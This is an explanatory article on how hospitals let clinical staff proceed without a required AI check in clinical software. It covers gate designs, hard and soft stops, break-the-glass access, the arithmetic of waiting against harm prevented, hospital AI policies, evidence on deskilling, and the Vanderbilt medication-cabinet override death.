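# Emergency bypass of AI assistance in clinical software

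## What does it mean to bypass AI assistance in clinical software?

Emergency bypass of AI assistance means going ahead with a patient's care without an AI check that the hospital's software normally requires. For example, suppose a doctor orders metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug, for a patient who is vomiting on a ward. The hospital sends every new order to an AI model that looks for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, and the drawer of the drug cabinet stays locked until the result arrives. If the result is late, the nurse can wait, ring the pharmacist, or bypass the check by pressing a button that opens the drawer.

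An AI check can catch real problems even when there is no emergency and the drug is a common one, which is when bypassing it may look like the easy choice. The National University Health System in Singapore (NUHS, 2026) describes an order that paired metoclopramide with olanzapine, an antipsychotic. Together the two can cause movement disorders, and an AI tool called MedVerify flagged the order for a pharmacist. Pharmacists at NUHS review almost 6,600 medication orders a day. MedVerify was about 95% accurate in early testing. If that held in use, it would still give some 330 wrong answers a day at that volume.

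For drug orders, the cabinet scene is slightly ahead of current practice. NUHS plans to roll out its tools from the end of 2027, and Collins reports in *No longer a distant concept, AI is in health-system pharmacy* that AI-assisted order verification is at the pilot stage in US hospitals. Many cabinets already keep a drug locked up until a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but nurses can take it earlier when they must. Hospitals call this a cabinet override.

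### Three ways of wiring AI in

AI decision support is software that uses a model to give clinicians a prediction, warning or recommendation about a patient. Whether anyone needs to bypass it depends mostly on where the hospital puts it.

Some AI assistance runs only when someone asks for it, as when a doctor types a puzzling case into a chatbot. A doctor in a hurry can skip the chatbot, and the software lets them continue without it.

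AI assistance can also run in the background, scoring every patient and showing the result as a flag in the chart. Clinicians may miss these flags. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study of decision support without AI, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice a noninterruptive flag, and some said they put such flags off and then forgot them. Many still found the interrupting version annoying. A missed flag may harm the patient, but again it does not block the clinician's work, so there is nothing to bypass.

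The drug cabinet is an example of the third arrangement, an AI gate, which is a point in the software where the user must wait for or respond to the AI before continuing. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes an example from radiology, in which software reads prostate scans semi-autonomously and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Users must also be able to send a scan to a radiologist themselves, for instance because the image is poor, and should document why.

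Only a gate needs a bypass control, because only at a gate do staff have to do something to continue without the AI, and they can't do it unless someone has built a way through beforehand. In the other two arrangements, they can simply carry on with their work. A tool can easily move from one arrangement to another. For example, a sepsis score in the margin of the chart becomes a gate when the hospital requires doctors to respond to it before discharging the patient, even though the model hasn't changed.

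This is easy to miss in general discussions of human oversight. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), calls "human-in-the-loop" "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and tries to define it. At the point of care, its description of oversight covers who starts the AI, who receives the output, how the screen presents it, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it. Accepting, modifying and overriding all require an output, which the nurse at the cabinet does not have.

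Gates also differ in how easily users can get past them. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the action until the user takes another step. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, say this step is typically a call to a pharmacist or medical specialist. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count a block as a hard stop if the user cannot take the action at all or can take it only when a third party overrides the block.

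When a gate in clinical software is waiting on an AI, the type of stop determines whether staff can bypass it. A soft stop has a built-in bypass because the nurse can continue with one click. A hard stop with no exceptions has no bypass, so the patient waits until the server responds. If a pharmacist can lift the hard stop, they can review the order while doing so. The pharmacist is then the fallback check, meaning the human or rule-based check that replaces the AI during a bypass. Feldman and colleagues report that well-designed hard stops are better than soft stops at changing unsafe plans. A hospital that uses hard stops for this protection will also have more patients waiting when its AI is slow or unavailable.

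### Six events that look alike

The same metoclopramide can reach the same patient without the AI's approval in at least six ways.

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Staff go on, by a route the hospital has sanctioned, without the AI step that the software normally requires | The result is late; the nurse presses the button, gives a reason and takes the drug |
| Override | A clinician sees the AI's output and decides against it | The doctor reads the warning about olanzapine, judges a single dose acceptable and signs |
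| Dismissed warning | A clinician closes the warning without weighing it | The doctor clicks the olanzapine warning away along with four others |
| Workaround | Staff get past the step by a route the hospital has not sanctioned, often without a record | The nurse takes the drug out under another patient's name |
| Downtime | The AI, or the whole record system, is unavailable to everyone | The server fails and the ward goes over to paper and the telephone |
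| Permanent switch-off | The hospital withdraws the AI step | The pharmacy committee removes the check after it has missed too many interactions |

A bypass skips the AI check for one patient and leaves it in place for the next. Deactivating the system turns the check off for all patients, and staff on shift do not make that decision. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, the people who oversee an AI system must have the authority and the technical means to deactivate it.

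In an override, unlike a bypass, the person has seen the software's output, but one instruction to staff can easily cover both. In the prostate case, users should send a scan to a radiologist if the image is poor or if the output doesn't fit the scan. Rejecting an output that doesn't fit is an override, while sending on a poor image before the software has read it is a bypass. Both end with a radiologist reading the scan, so a careless log would record them the same way.

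An audit can mislead if it combines bypasses, overrides and downtime. Suppose the gate handles 1,000 orders in a month and staff bypass it on 20 of them. The bypass rate, which is bypasses divided by all the occasions on which the software required the AI step, is 2%. The model produces a warning on 50 of the remaining orders, and doctors override 30 of these, or 60%. One night the server goes down and another 200 orders go through on paper. An audit that counts all of these as "proceeded without AI approval" would report 250 orders out of 1,200, or about 21%. Staff would appear to be ignoring the software, although 200 of the 250 orders were due to the server failure. The total would also hide the 60% override rate, which might mean that the model's warnings are poor. None of these figures include workarounds, so a ward where nurses routinely take drugs out under the wrong name would look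 best.

Research on older, mostly rule-based warnings already has this problem. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of warnings aimed at physicians. Ten reported an override rate, and Ray and colleagues had to define overrides broadly enough to include dismissals and non-response. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. This gap matters because in one study they discuss, drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so ranking warnings by override rate alone would have put the wrong type first.

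Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, point out that a clinician may override a warning because it is a duplicate, it comes at the wrong moment, or the patient is a known exception. A high override rate therefore does not show that staff are careless, and the paper advises nurse managers against relying on a single override rate.

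When staff dismiss warnings, the usual explanation is alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings unread after too many unhelpful ones. The term is common in this literature, but researchers rarely measure it. Among the 22 reviews, Ray and colleagues found one that offered a working measure, which was a count of the warnings. They propose looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, but have not yet tested this. Alert fatigue in this sense concerns warnings that someone received, and a nurse who bypasses a late check has received no warning that night. However, a nurse who has seen many useless checks may well be quicker to bypass one.

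### Break-the-glass

The idea of an approved way around a safeguard came into clinical software through patient privacy. In an emergency, "break-the-glass" access opens a restricted patient record immediately, and someone reviews the access afterwards. The name comes from the glass pane over a fire alarm or extinguisher. *Healthcare fail open vs fail closed*, a 2013 post on a health-care security blog, uses that pane to illustrate "fail-open" design, which allows in an emergency what is normally prohibited.

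*Break-Glass* (2004), an early statement on emergency access to medical systems from three trade associations of equipment makers (NEMA, COCIR and JIRA), dealt with operators who could not log in or whose login was not working properly. A hospital in Porto soon took up the case in which access controls work as designed but keep out a doctor who needs access. Similar problems arise when clinicians must wait for an AI model before proceeding, since the model may fail to answer, or may work normally but still be too slow for the patient.

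*How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes the Porto design, built for a record system that more than 500 doctors used every day. When a doctor searches for a patient, the software checks the doctor's permissions. If the doctor lacks permission, a message says that the doctor can still open the record but that the system will log everything from then on. The screen freezes until the doctor either chooses a reason and agrees, or backs out. If the doctor agrees, the software looks up who is responsible for that doctor and notifies them. Ferreira and colleagues summarized the principle as maximum freedom combined with maximum responsibility.

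Without the Porto design, staff at the hospital could work around the rules by walking into the medical records room and reading whatever was there. They risked punishment only if someone happened to notice and found it suspicious. The design offered an equally quick route that left a trace. Whether this worked was not yet clear, because the hospital had not fully introduced the policy when the paper was written. The researchers already worried that managers would get too many notifications to read them.

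The HIPAA security rule, a 2003 US regulation that protects electronic health information, requires organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary health information during an emergency (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). The rule labels this procedure "Required", while automatic logoff and encryption have the more flexible label "Addressable". A separate standard in the same section requires organisations to record and examine activity in their systems.

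Under the federal guide for certifying record software, *Emergency access* (2024), hospitals should set up emergency access in advance, and its use should be an auditable event. What counts as an emergency depends on law, hospital policy and the standard of care. The guide expressly includes normal patient care in which timely access becomes critical, so the vomiting patient would probably qualify. HealtheConnections, a US exchange through which separate providers share records, has a stricter rule. Its *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) allows access without the patient's consent only in a medical emergency, and only to organisations that routinely manage such emergencies.

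The American Medical Association explains in *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* that HIPAA does not require a break-the-glass screen on every sensitive chart. It raises the point because some hospitals put the screen in front of all their own employees' records. Anyone outside the care team must then authenticate again and give a specific reason, and compliance staff monitor each access. The AMA would limit the screen to employees who request it, because the extra steps take time from the clinicians treating them. Used this way, break-the-glass adds a barrier to records instead of providing quick access in an emergency.

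Like break-the-glass access to patient records, an AI bypass allows the action immediately and records it for later review. Breaking the glass overrides a privacy barrier and gives the doctor more information about the patient, which if anything makes treatment safer, so nothing needs to replace the barrier. But a nurse who bypasses an AI check loses a safety barrier and acts with less information. An AI bypass therefore needs a fallback check, even if that is only a glance down the patient's drug list for olanzapine.

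Review after an AI bypass also serves a different purpose from review after break-the-glass access, because there may still be time to help the patient. Even if the model's answer arrives ten minutes late, ward staff can use it to watch for movement disorders or hold the next dose. When a colleague has read a record out of curiosity, review can't undo the breach, and its value lies in deterring the next one. A hospital that copied break-the-glass exactly, with a compliance officer reading the log at the end of the month, would miss the chance to help the patient.

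### How much direct evidence exists

Direct evidence on AI bypass controls is thin. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to May 2025 and included 45 studies of clinicians using AI decision support. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and two in real clinical environments. Eighteen measured what clinicians did, mostly whether they agreed with the AI or changed their minds after its advice. Both measures require the clinician to have received the advice, so neither can detect a bypass.

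That review was not designed to find bypasses, and it excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it could have missed a small hospital pilot. Research on AI in live care has grown since then, including work on an AI safety net in Kenyan clinics, but that work concerns warnings clinicians could see.

Four older hospital controls have to stand in for AI checks as evidence about bypass. Automated dispensing cabinets are the closest match, because a nurse who takes a drug before the pharmacist's review skips a safety check by a sanctioned route. Hospitals may call this an override, but in the terms used for AI it is a bypass. Barcode scanning, in which nurses scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it, is the most relevant control for studying workarounds. Most of what researchers know about overrides and alert fatigue comes from warnings on electronic orders, and experience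 with logging and reviewing exceptions comes from break-the-glass emergency access to restricted records. None of the four has the same timing as an AI check. A pharmacist may take many minutes to reach an order, while a model usually takes seconds, so how often nurses override cabinets is a poor guide to how often they would bypass an AI that is working normally. It is probably a better guide to what they do when the AI stalls.

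## When should staff be allowed to proceed without the AI?

Software that blocks an order without giving staff a quick way past it can harm patients, even if the block has a good reason. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a drug-interaction alert at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule, not AI, but a late or mistaken AI gate would delay an order in the same way.

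*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of an alert meant to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing the pair. From August 2006, Strom and Schinnar's team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to either the existing phone calls or a "nearly hard-stop" alert that refused the second drug. Clinicians could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. They used the second route only seven times.

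The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have fired. Strom and Schinnar describe the alert group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure compares odds. The reordering rate was 42.8% in the alert group and 86.5% in the control group, a reduction of about half. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the groups still differed at the end.

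Four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the preventive antibiotic they needed. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The team found no record of an infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still stopped the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

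The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would first have to review the records of patients who received both drugs and look for bleeding. But four delays is a lot when only 52 patients in that group had orders that set off the alert. The delays happened even though clinicians could phone the pharmacist at any time. The alert's wording may have contributed. It directed clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic to the pharmacy, but directed those ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic, with no route for a patient who urgently needed both. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

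Most studies of prescribing alerts would have missed delays like these. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and 58 found better prescribing. Only 11 reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Strom told HCPLive, a medical news site, that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. He gave the example of a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

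### A hard stop that worked

Cleveland Clinic used a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests and reported no safety problems. Its doctors often ordered a test that a colleague had already ordered that day. The clinic first tried a warning that doctors could dismiss, but busy doctors clicked through it. In 2011 it began blocking the second order, at first for a dozen tests and eventually for nearly 1,300.

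Doctors who still wanted the duplicate had to phone the laboratory's client services desk, which recorded their name, department and reason. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) quotes Gary Procop, who helped lead the project, as saying that physicians made him add this option. Doctors used it for only 3% of orders. In *Reducing duplicate testing*, Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) found that the hard stop prevented the duplicate 92.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for a version that doctors could dismiss on screen. Part of the difference may be due to the setting, because the clinic used the dismissible version at its regional hospitals, where half the doctors were in private practice.

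Procop (2014) reports in *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization* that a review of the first year's safety data found no problems. Before activating the block, the clinic left out any test that doctors disagreed about, and an IT specialist could quickly remove a test from the list if it caused trouble. The block also showed the most recent result of the same test, so the doctor usually had the information already.

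Even so, many doctors did not read the message. Procop told Physician's Weekly that they tried several times to click past the block before realising that they had to phone. A doctor in a hurry may therefore miss bypass instructions written on the screen. The savings figures also leave out the time doctors spent on the phone, as *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) points out. In that study, an emergency department put a red outline around the checkbox of any test already ordered during the visit, and blocked nothing. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans, but did not change significantly for drugs. If a cue like this is enough, the hospital doesn't need a block or a way to bypass it.

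### Comparing the harm of waiting with the harm prevented

Both hospitals let clinicians past the block with a phone call, so that option alone can't explain why only one had to stop. The larger difference is how much harm waiting could do. A patient in Cleveland who didn't get a second blood test was rarely worse off, while a patient in Philadelphia could go three days without protection against clots. This suggests that staff should proceed without a check when the expected harm of waiting for it exceeds the expected harm it would prevent.

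Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 order in 500 is dangerous, that the AI catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and that each one it catches would have done 100 units of harm. On average, the check prevents 1/500 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.16 units of harm per order. If a patient is having a seizure and delay does 0.5 units of harm a minute, waiting is worthwhile for up to 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds. If the order is a routine tablet for a stable patient and delay does 0.001 units of harm a minute, waiting is worthwhile for up to 160 minutes. If delay does 0.01 units of harm a minute to the vomiting patient who needs metoclopramide, the nurse should wait up to 16 minutes.

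When deciding whether to bypass the AI, a nurse should count only the time she still expects to wait, because the time she has already waited is lost either way. But that lost time helps her estimate how much longer the wait will be. If a model normally answers in three seconds and has returned nothing after a minute, it has probably stalled, and she may have much longer to wait.

The basic sum leaves out several factors that can change the answer. The table adds three of them, one at a time, to the same invented example.

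| Change to the example | Harm the check prevents per order | Longest worthwhile wait, urgent (0.5 units a minute) | Longest worthwhile wait, routine (0.001 units a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 units | 19 seconds | 160 minutes |
| The AI also flags 5% of safe orders, and each false alarm costs 1 unit | 0.11 units | 13 seconds | 110 minutes |
| A nurse's look down the drug list would catch half of the same errors | 0.08 units | 10 seconds | 80 minutes |
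| 1 order in 50 is dangerous, instead of 1 in 500 | 1.6 units | 3 minutes | 27 hours |

False alarms reduce the value of the check because they delay or change treatment that was fine. In this example, if each one did more than about 3.2 units of harm, the check would do more harm than good. The hospital should then fix or remove it rather than rely on staff to bypass it every time.

Staff should also wait less time for the AI if there is a fallback check, because the bypass then adds only the risk of errors that the AI would catch and the fallback would miss. A shorter wait also makes sense if a late warning can still stop the second dose, since only the first dose then goes without the AI's protection.

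The last row shows why urgency alone doesn't determine whether staff should bypass the check. A sick patient on many drugs may be more likely than average to receive a dangerous order, so the check can be more valuable when staff most want to skip it. In the example, even a patient losing 0.5 units a minute should wait up to three minutes for the check if 1 order in 50 is dangerous.

The harm from each minute of delay also rarely stays the same. An hour without warfarin usually matters little, but three days may matter a lot. Even at the low, steady rate of 0.001 units a minute, a three-day delay adds up to 4.3 units. If the check catches 80% of dangerous orders, that wait would be worthwhile only if at least 1 order in 19 were dangerous. An order for warfarin and the antibiotic together might well meet that threshold, but most orders that go through a general AI check would not.

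A nurse can't do this arithmetic at the drug cabinet, and nobody knows the exact figures. The hospital can make rough estimates in advance and use them to set time limits for groups of drugs and types of ward. Staff would then need to know only which limit applies.

### Grounds for a bypass

Hospitals can also list the situations in which staff are usually right to proceed without the AI. Most involve imminent harm, an AI that is down or slow, a patient or data outside the tool's intended use, plainly wrong output, or a patient's refusal.

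Staff should be allowed to proceed without the AI when waiting for it could cause imminent harm. Under the established test for drug cabinets, a nurse may take a drug before the pharmacist has reviewed the order if the delay would significantly compromise the patient. Naloxone for an opioid overdose clearly meets this test, while metoclopramide for ordinary vomiting usually would not.

This test considers only the harm of waiting, so it can be too strict for a low-risk drug, where a long wait adds very little safety, and too loose for a high-risk one. It also assumes a slow check. A pharmacist may take many minutes to reach an order, but an AI that is working normally takes seconds, and few patients come to harm in that time. If a hospital applies the cabinet test to an AI gate, imminent harm will mostly justify a bypass when the AI has stalled or when staff would need a long time to respond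 to it.

**The AI is down or slow.** If one result is late, the nurse applies the waiting rule to that patient. If the AI is down for everyone, the hospital should decide once whether staff proceed without it and announce the decision, so that each nurse doesn't have to work out whether the system will come back.

Guidance on AI outages is still scarce in 2026. The Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonprofit education and research organisation, published a template AI policy for hospitals in August. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) addresses lost connections in its module on ambient documentation tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It advises hospitals with unreliable broadband to find out before deployment how the tool behaves when the connection drops, and to make sure staff have a "clear, practiced fallback" to writing notes by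 hand. The modules on diagnostic AI and predictive alerts contain no similar instruction, although a missing warning can hurt a patient much faster than a missing note.

The same advice would suit an AI gate, but the fallback is harder to staff. Pharmacists at NUHS, the Singapore hospital group, handle an average of about 275 orders an hour. If a group of that size relied on AI to screen its orders, a two-hour outage would send about 550 orders to the fallback check at that rate. The pharmacists might not be able to examine them all closely. The waiting rule suggests starting with the orders where a mistake is most likely and would do the most damage, and letting the low-risk ones through. Small hospitals may not have a pharmacist on site at night, so they should choose a fallback that the night staff can carry out.

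Staff should be allowed to proceed without the AI when the patient or the data fall outside the tool's intended use. A model tested only on adults may do little better than guess about a newborn. For that patient, it is less likely to catch a dangerous order and more likely to raise a false alarm, so its check may not be worth even a short wait. The same is true when the input is bad, such as a blurred prostate scan.

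Staff often can't tell that a patient is outside the tool's range. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) caution in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that the polyp detector they tested may miss abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, because this tissue can look different from the tissue in the detector's training images. If the detector missed it, the endoscopist would see a normal-looking screen with no warning.

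KHI raises a similar worry about rural hospitals, since developers mostly validate their tools on data from large urban ones. It advises hospitals to ask vendors about this and record the answer, even if it is "not validated". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants AI tools to have agreed standards like those for drug labels, with indications and contraindications. A list of contraindications would give staff a clear reason to bypass the AI, and the hospital could configure the gate so that it doesn't apply to patients who have one.

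**The output is plainly wrong.** If the AI warns about a dose for a 7 kg infant but the patient is a 70 kg adult, staff should not have to wait. This is an override, because they have seen the output. The fault justifies a bypass on the next order if it is likely to affect other patients before someone fixes it. KHI advises hospitals to name the role that staff should call when an output looks wrong, such as the charge nurse and then the chief medical officer. Under KHI's template, the chief medical officer can suspend a tool immediately if its performance degrades or it threatens patient safety.

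The word "plainly" matters because people are poor at spotting subtler mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of clinicians using AI and found that readers' accuracy dropped sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In one trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Poor performance across many patients is even harder to notice. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in use that scored 0.63 in an independent test, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No single wrong answer would have revealed that, so this ground for bypass can't replace regular testing by the hospital.

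**The patient refuses.** Staff may then proceed without the AI because the patient has a right to decide, a reason that has little to do with the waiting rule. This ground is best established for note-writing tools. KHI advises hospitals to tell patients before turning the tool on and to record any refusal in standard wording. The clinician then writes the notes by hand.

For diagnostic and treatment tools, KHI recommends that, at a minimum, patients know when AI has materially influenced a diagnosis or recommendation and can ask for a plain-language explanation. This minimum doesn't include a right to refuse the AI. If a hospital lets patients refuse a required AI check, the clinician should explain what the check is for and who will do it instead. A patient who objects to software reading their record may be happy for a pharmacist to read it.

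### What patients and staff lose without the AI

The waiting rule requires an estimate of what the AI adds, which trials provide for some tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. A clinic that went back to standard reading would expect to find about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, even with two radiologists, a much stronger fallback than most hospitals could arrange during an outage.

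Staff can also lose almost nothing by working without the AI. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an early general-purpose model. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is several generations behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how much physicians would lose today.

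A second loss, which is harder to measure, is that clinicians who get used to the AI may become worse at the task themselves, leaving the fallback check weaker than the hospital assumes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

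A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations that experienced doctors did without AI. According to Sánchez, the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth, after the doctors began using AI routinely. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because other changes during the same period could have contributed to the drop.

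The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
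| 7 inexperienced endoscopists (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while using the AI.

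The Norwegian trial was just large enough to count against a lasting loss as big as the Polish one, but its data are consistent with a smaller loss. The Polish fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval was 0.76 to 1.12. The result for the inexperienced group is weaker evidence because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

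The two studies could also both be right, because the Polish study examined doctors who were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian trial examined doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors have to search for themselves again.

The outcome measures also differed. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, and in an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors stopped noticing the smallest growths, only the Polish measure could register the change.

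The groups may also have relied on the AI to different degrees. It made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians, who may have paid it little attention. If so, they had less to lose when it was removed. The inexperienced group was still learning. An average of about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

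The Polish study is the closer match for bypasses, because a nurse or doctor who bypasses an AI gate has usually been using the AI all week and has to do without it for one patient. The Norwegian trial is a better guide to what happens when a hospital switches a tool off for good. The Polish study has the weaker design, so hospitals shouldn't assume that their staff will lose a fifth of their ability. But its result is reason enough to check how well the fallback works now, instead of relying on how well staff performed before the AI arrived.

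Regular practice without the AI would help with this and give the hospital a current figure for the waiting rule. KHI similarly recommends that residents be able to interpret a basic chest X-ray unaided before they rely on radiology AI.

### Hospital policies

Written policies mostly cover clinicians who disagree with an AI, and give much less guidance to those still waiting for its output. KHI's template is a set of checkboxes for hospitals to adapt, and it binds nobody until a hospital adopts it. KHI recommends that most hospitals choose the option that lets clinicians override any AI alert without penalty. It warns that workflows can penalise overrides implicitly as well as openly, and it wants the chief medical officer to review override patterns in case an alert's threshold needs adjusting.

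The template's module on diagnostic AI goes a little further. Hospitals may not use AI outputs to delay or override clinical judgment, and the clinician's assessment governs if the two differ. The word "delay" is the closest KHI comes to a rule on bypasses. Taken literally, it is broader than the waiting rule, because it would let clinicians skip any gate that holds up a decision they have already made, even a five-second check that often catches serious mistakes.

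KHI's training requirements could also create a need for bypasses. Staff must complete training and get written authorisation before they use any high-risk AI tool, and KHI notes that travelling and agency staff may miss the standard induction. An agency nurse on a night shift might then be unable to get a drug because the cabinet has an AI gate she isn't authorised to use. The hospital needs to decide beforehand whether she can bypass the gate or must find an authorised colleague.

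AMIA's proposed policies set no grounds for bypassing the AI. Their main principle is that AI tools with more potential for harm need more human oversight. This is sensible protection against a bad recommendation, but a clinician who proceeds without the AI has complete control over the decision and may still be less safe than with the AI's check.

At one hospital in Shenzhen, China, staff members' authority to override the AI depends on their role. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-bed ward for soft tissue injuries at Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital, where an AI platform suggests nursing tasks, diagnoses and treatments. Physicians can override any of its recommendations. Nurses can reject suggested tasks, such as measuring vital signs or turning a patient, but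 they must consult a physician before overriding advice on diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override.

The hospital is less forgiving than KHI about overrides that turn out badly. Its rules make clinicians liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation or from skipping the required verification, in which a physician reviews the AI's diagnosis against the clinical data before anyone uses it. Staff who fear blame may follow the AI when they should not, or wait for it when the patient needs immediate care.

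Dividing authority by role makes sense for decisions in which nurses have less training than physicians. It also adds a second wait, because the nurse must reach a physician. The published rules include no exception for a nurse who can't do so in time. A ward that adopted them could add a time limit based on the harm of delay. After that limit, the nurse could hold or give a treatment on their own judgment, and the physician would review the decision as soon as possible.

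## How should a bypass control work?

A bypass control has to let staff proceed quickly when a check is unavailable, without making a worse mistake easy. The best-known failure happened in December 2017 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A nurse used the override on a medication cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. The cabinet had no AI, but a control for bypassing an AI check could fail in most of the same ways.

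### The Vanderbilt error

The patient, a 75-year-old woman with a brain bleed, was alert and stable. While waiting for a scan, she asked for something to help with her claustrophobia, and her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The doctor entered the order at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. At 2:59 the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium from the cabinet by override. These times come from CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report by the federal agency that runs Medicare.

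Vaught used the override because she couldn't find the drug. The check she bypassed had finished ten minutes earlier. *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes the error step by step. ISMP is a US organisation that collects reports of drug errors.

| What happened | What the control lacked |
|---|---|
| Vaught typed "VE" in the patient's own list of drugs. The cabinet searched generic names, so nothing came up. | A search by both names, or a plain display of the approved order |
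| She switched to override, which let her search beyond that list. | A check on whether anyone had ordered the drug she was about to take |
| She typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. | A longer search term, and an override list without paralysing drugs |
| A red box stated that the drug should go with a STAT (immediate) order. She went on. | A question about this particular drug, such as whether the patient was on a ventilator |
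| The cabinet opened for one person. | A second person to read the label |
| She mixed the powder, although midazolam comes as a liquid, and injected it in an area with no barcode scanning. | A fallback check at the bedside |
| She left for another job. A technician watched by camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether the patient was breathing. | Monitoring after a drug that had skipped a check |

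The red box appeared because Vaught was using the override, and its message was about urgency. *A Healthcare Worker's Worst Fear* (2022), by the safety newsletter publisher Patient Safety Solutions, points out that she may well have thought the order was urgent because radiology was ready to send the patient back without a scan. Patient Safety Solutions wants a hard stop instead, requiring the nurse to confirm on screen that the patient was on a ventilator or that the drug was for inserting a breathing tube.

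Accounts of the warnings differ. At Vaught's trial, the hospital's medication safety director testified that the cabinet also had pocket labels and a pop-up message for paralysing drugs. According to ISMP, the hospital had no specific precautions in place before someone removed such a drug by override.

An alert to a pharmacist would probably have come too late. A transporter found the patient unresponsive about 25 to 30 minutes after the injection, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29. If those times are right, Vaught gave the drug within about five minutes of opening the cabinet. A pharmacist would have had to read and understand the alert and reach her in that time. For a drug that acts this fast, only a step before the drawer opens or at the bedside is reliable.

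Vaught made mistakes that no screen could rule out, most importantly not reading the name on the vial. But Patient Safety Solutions counts at least 19 points at which a different decision could have prevented the death, and most of those decisions were not hers alone.

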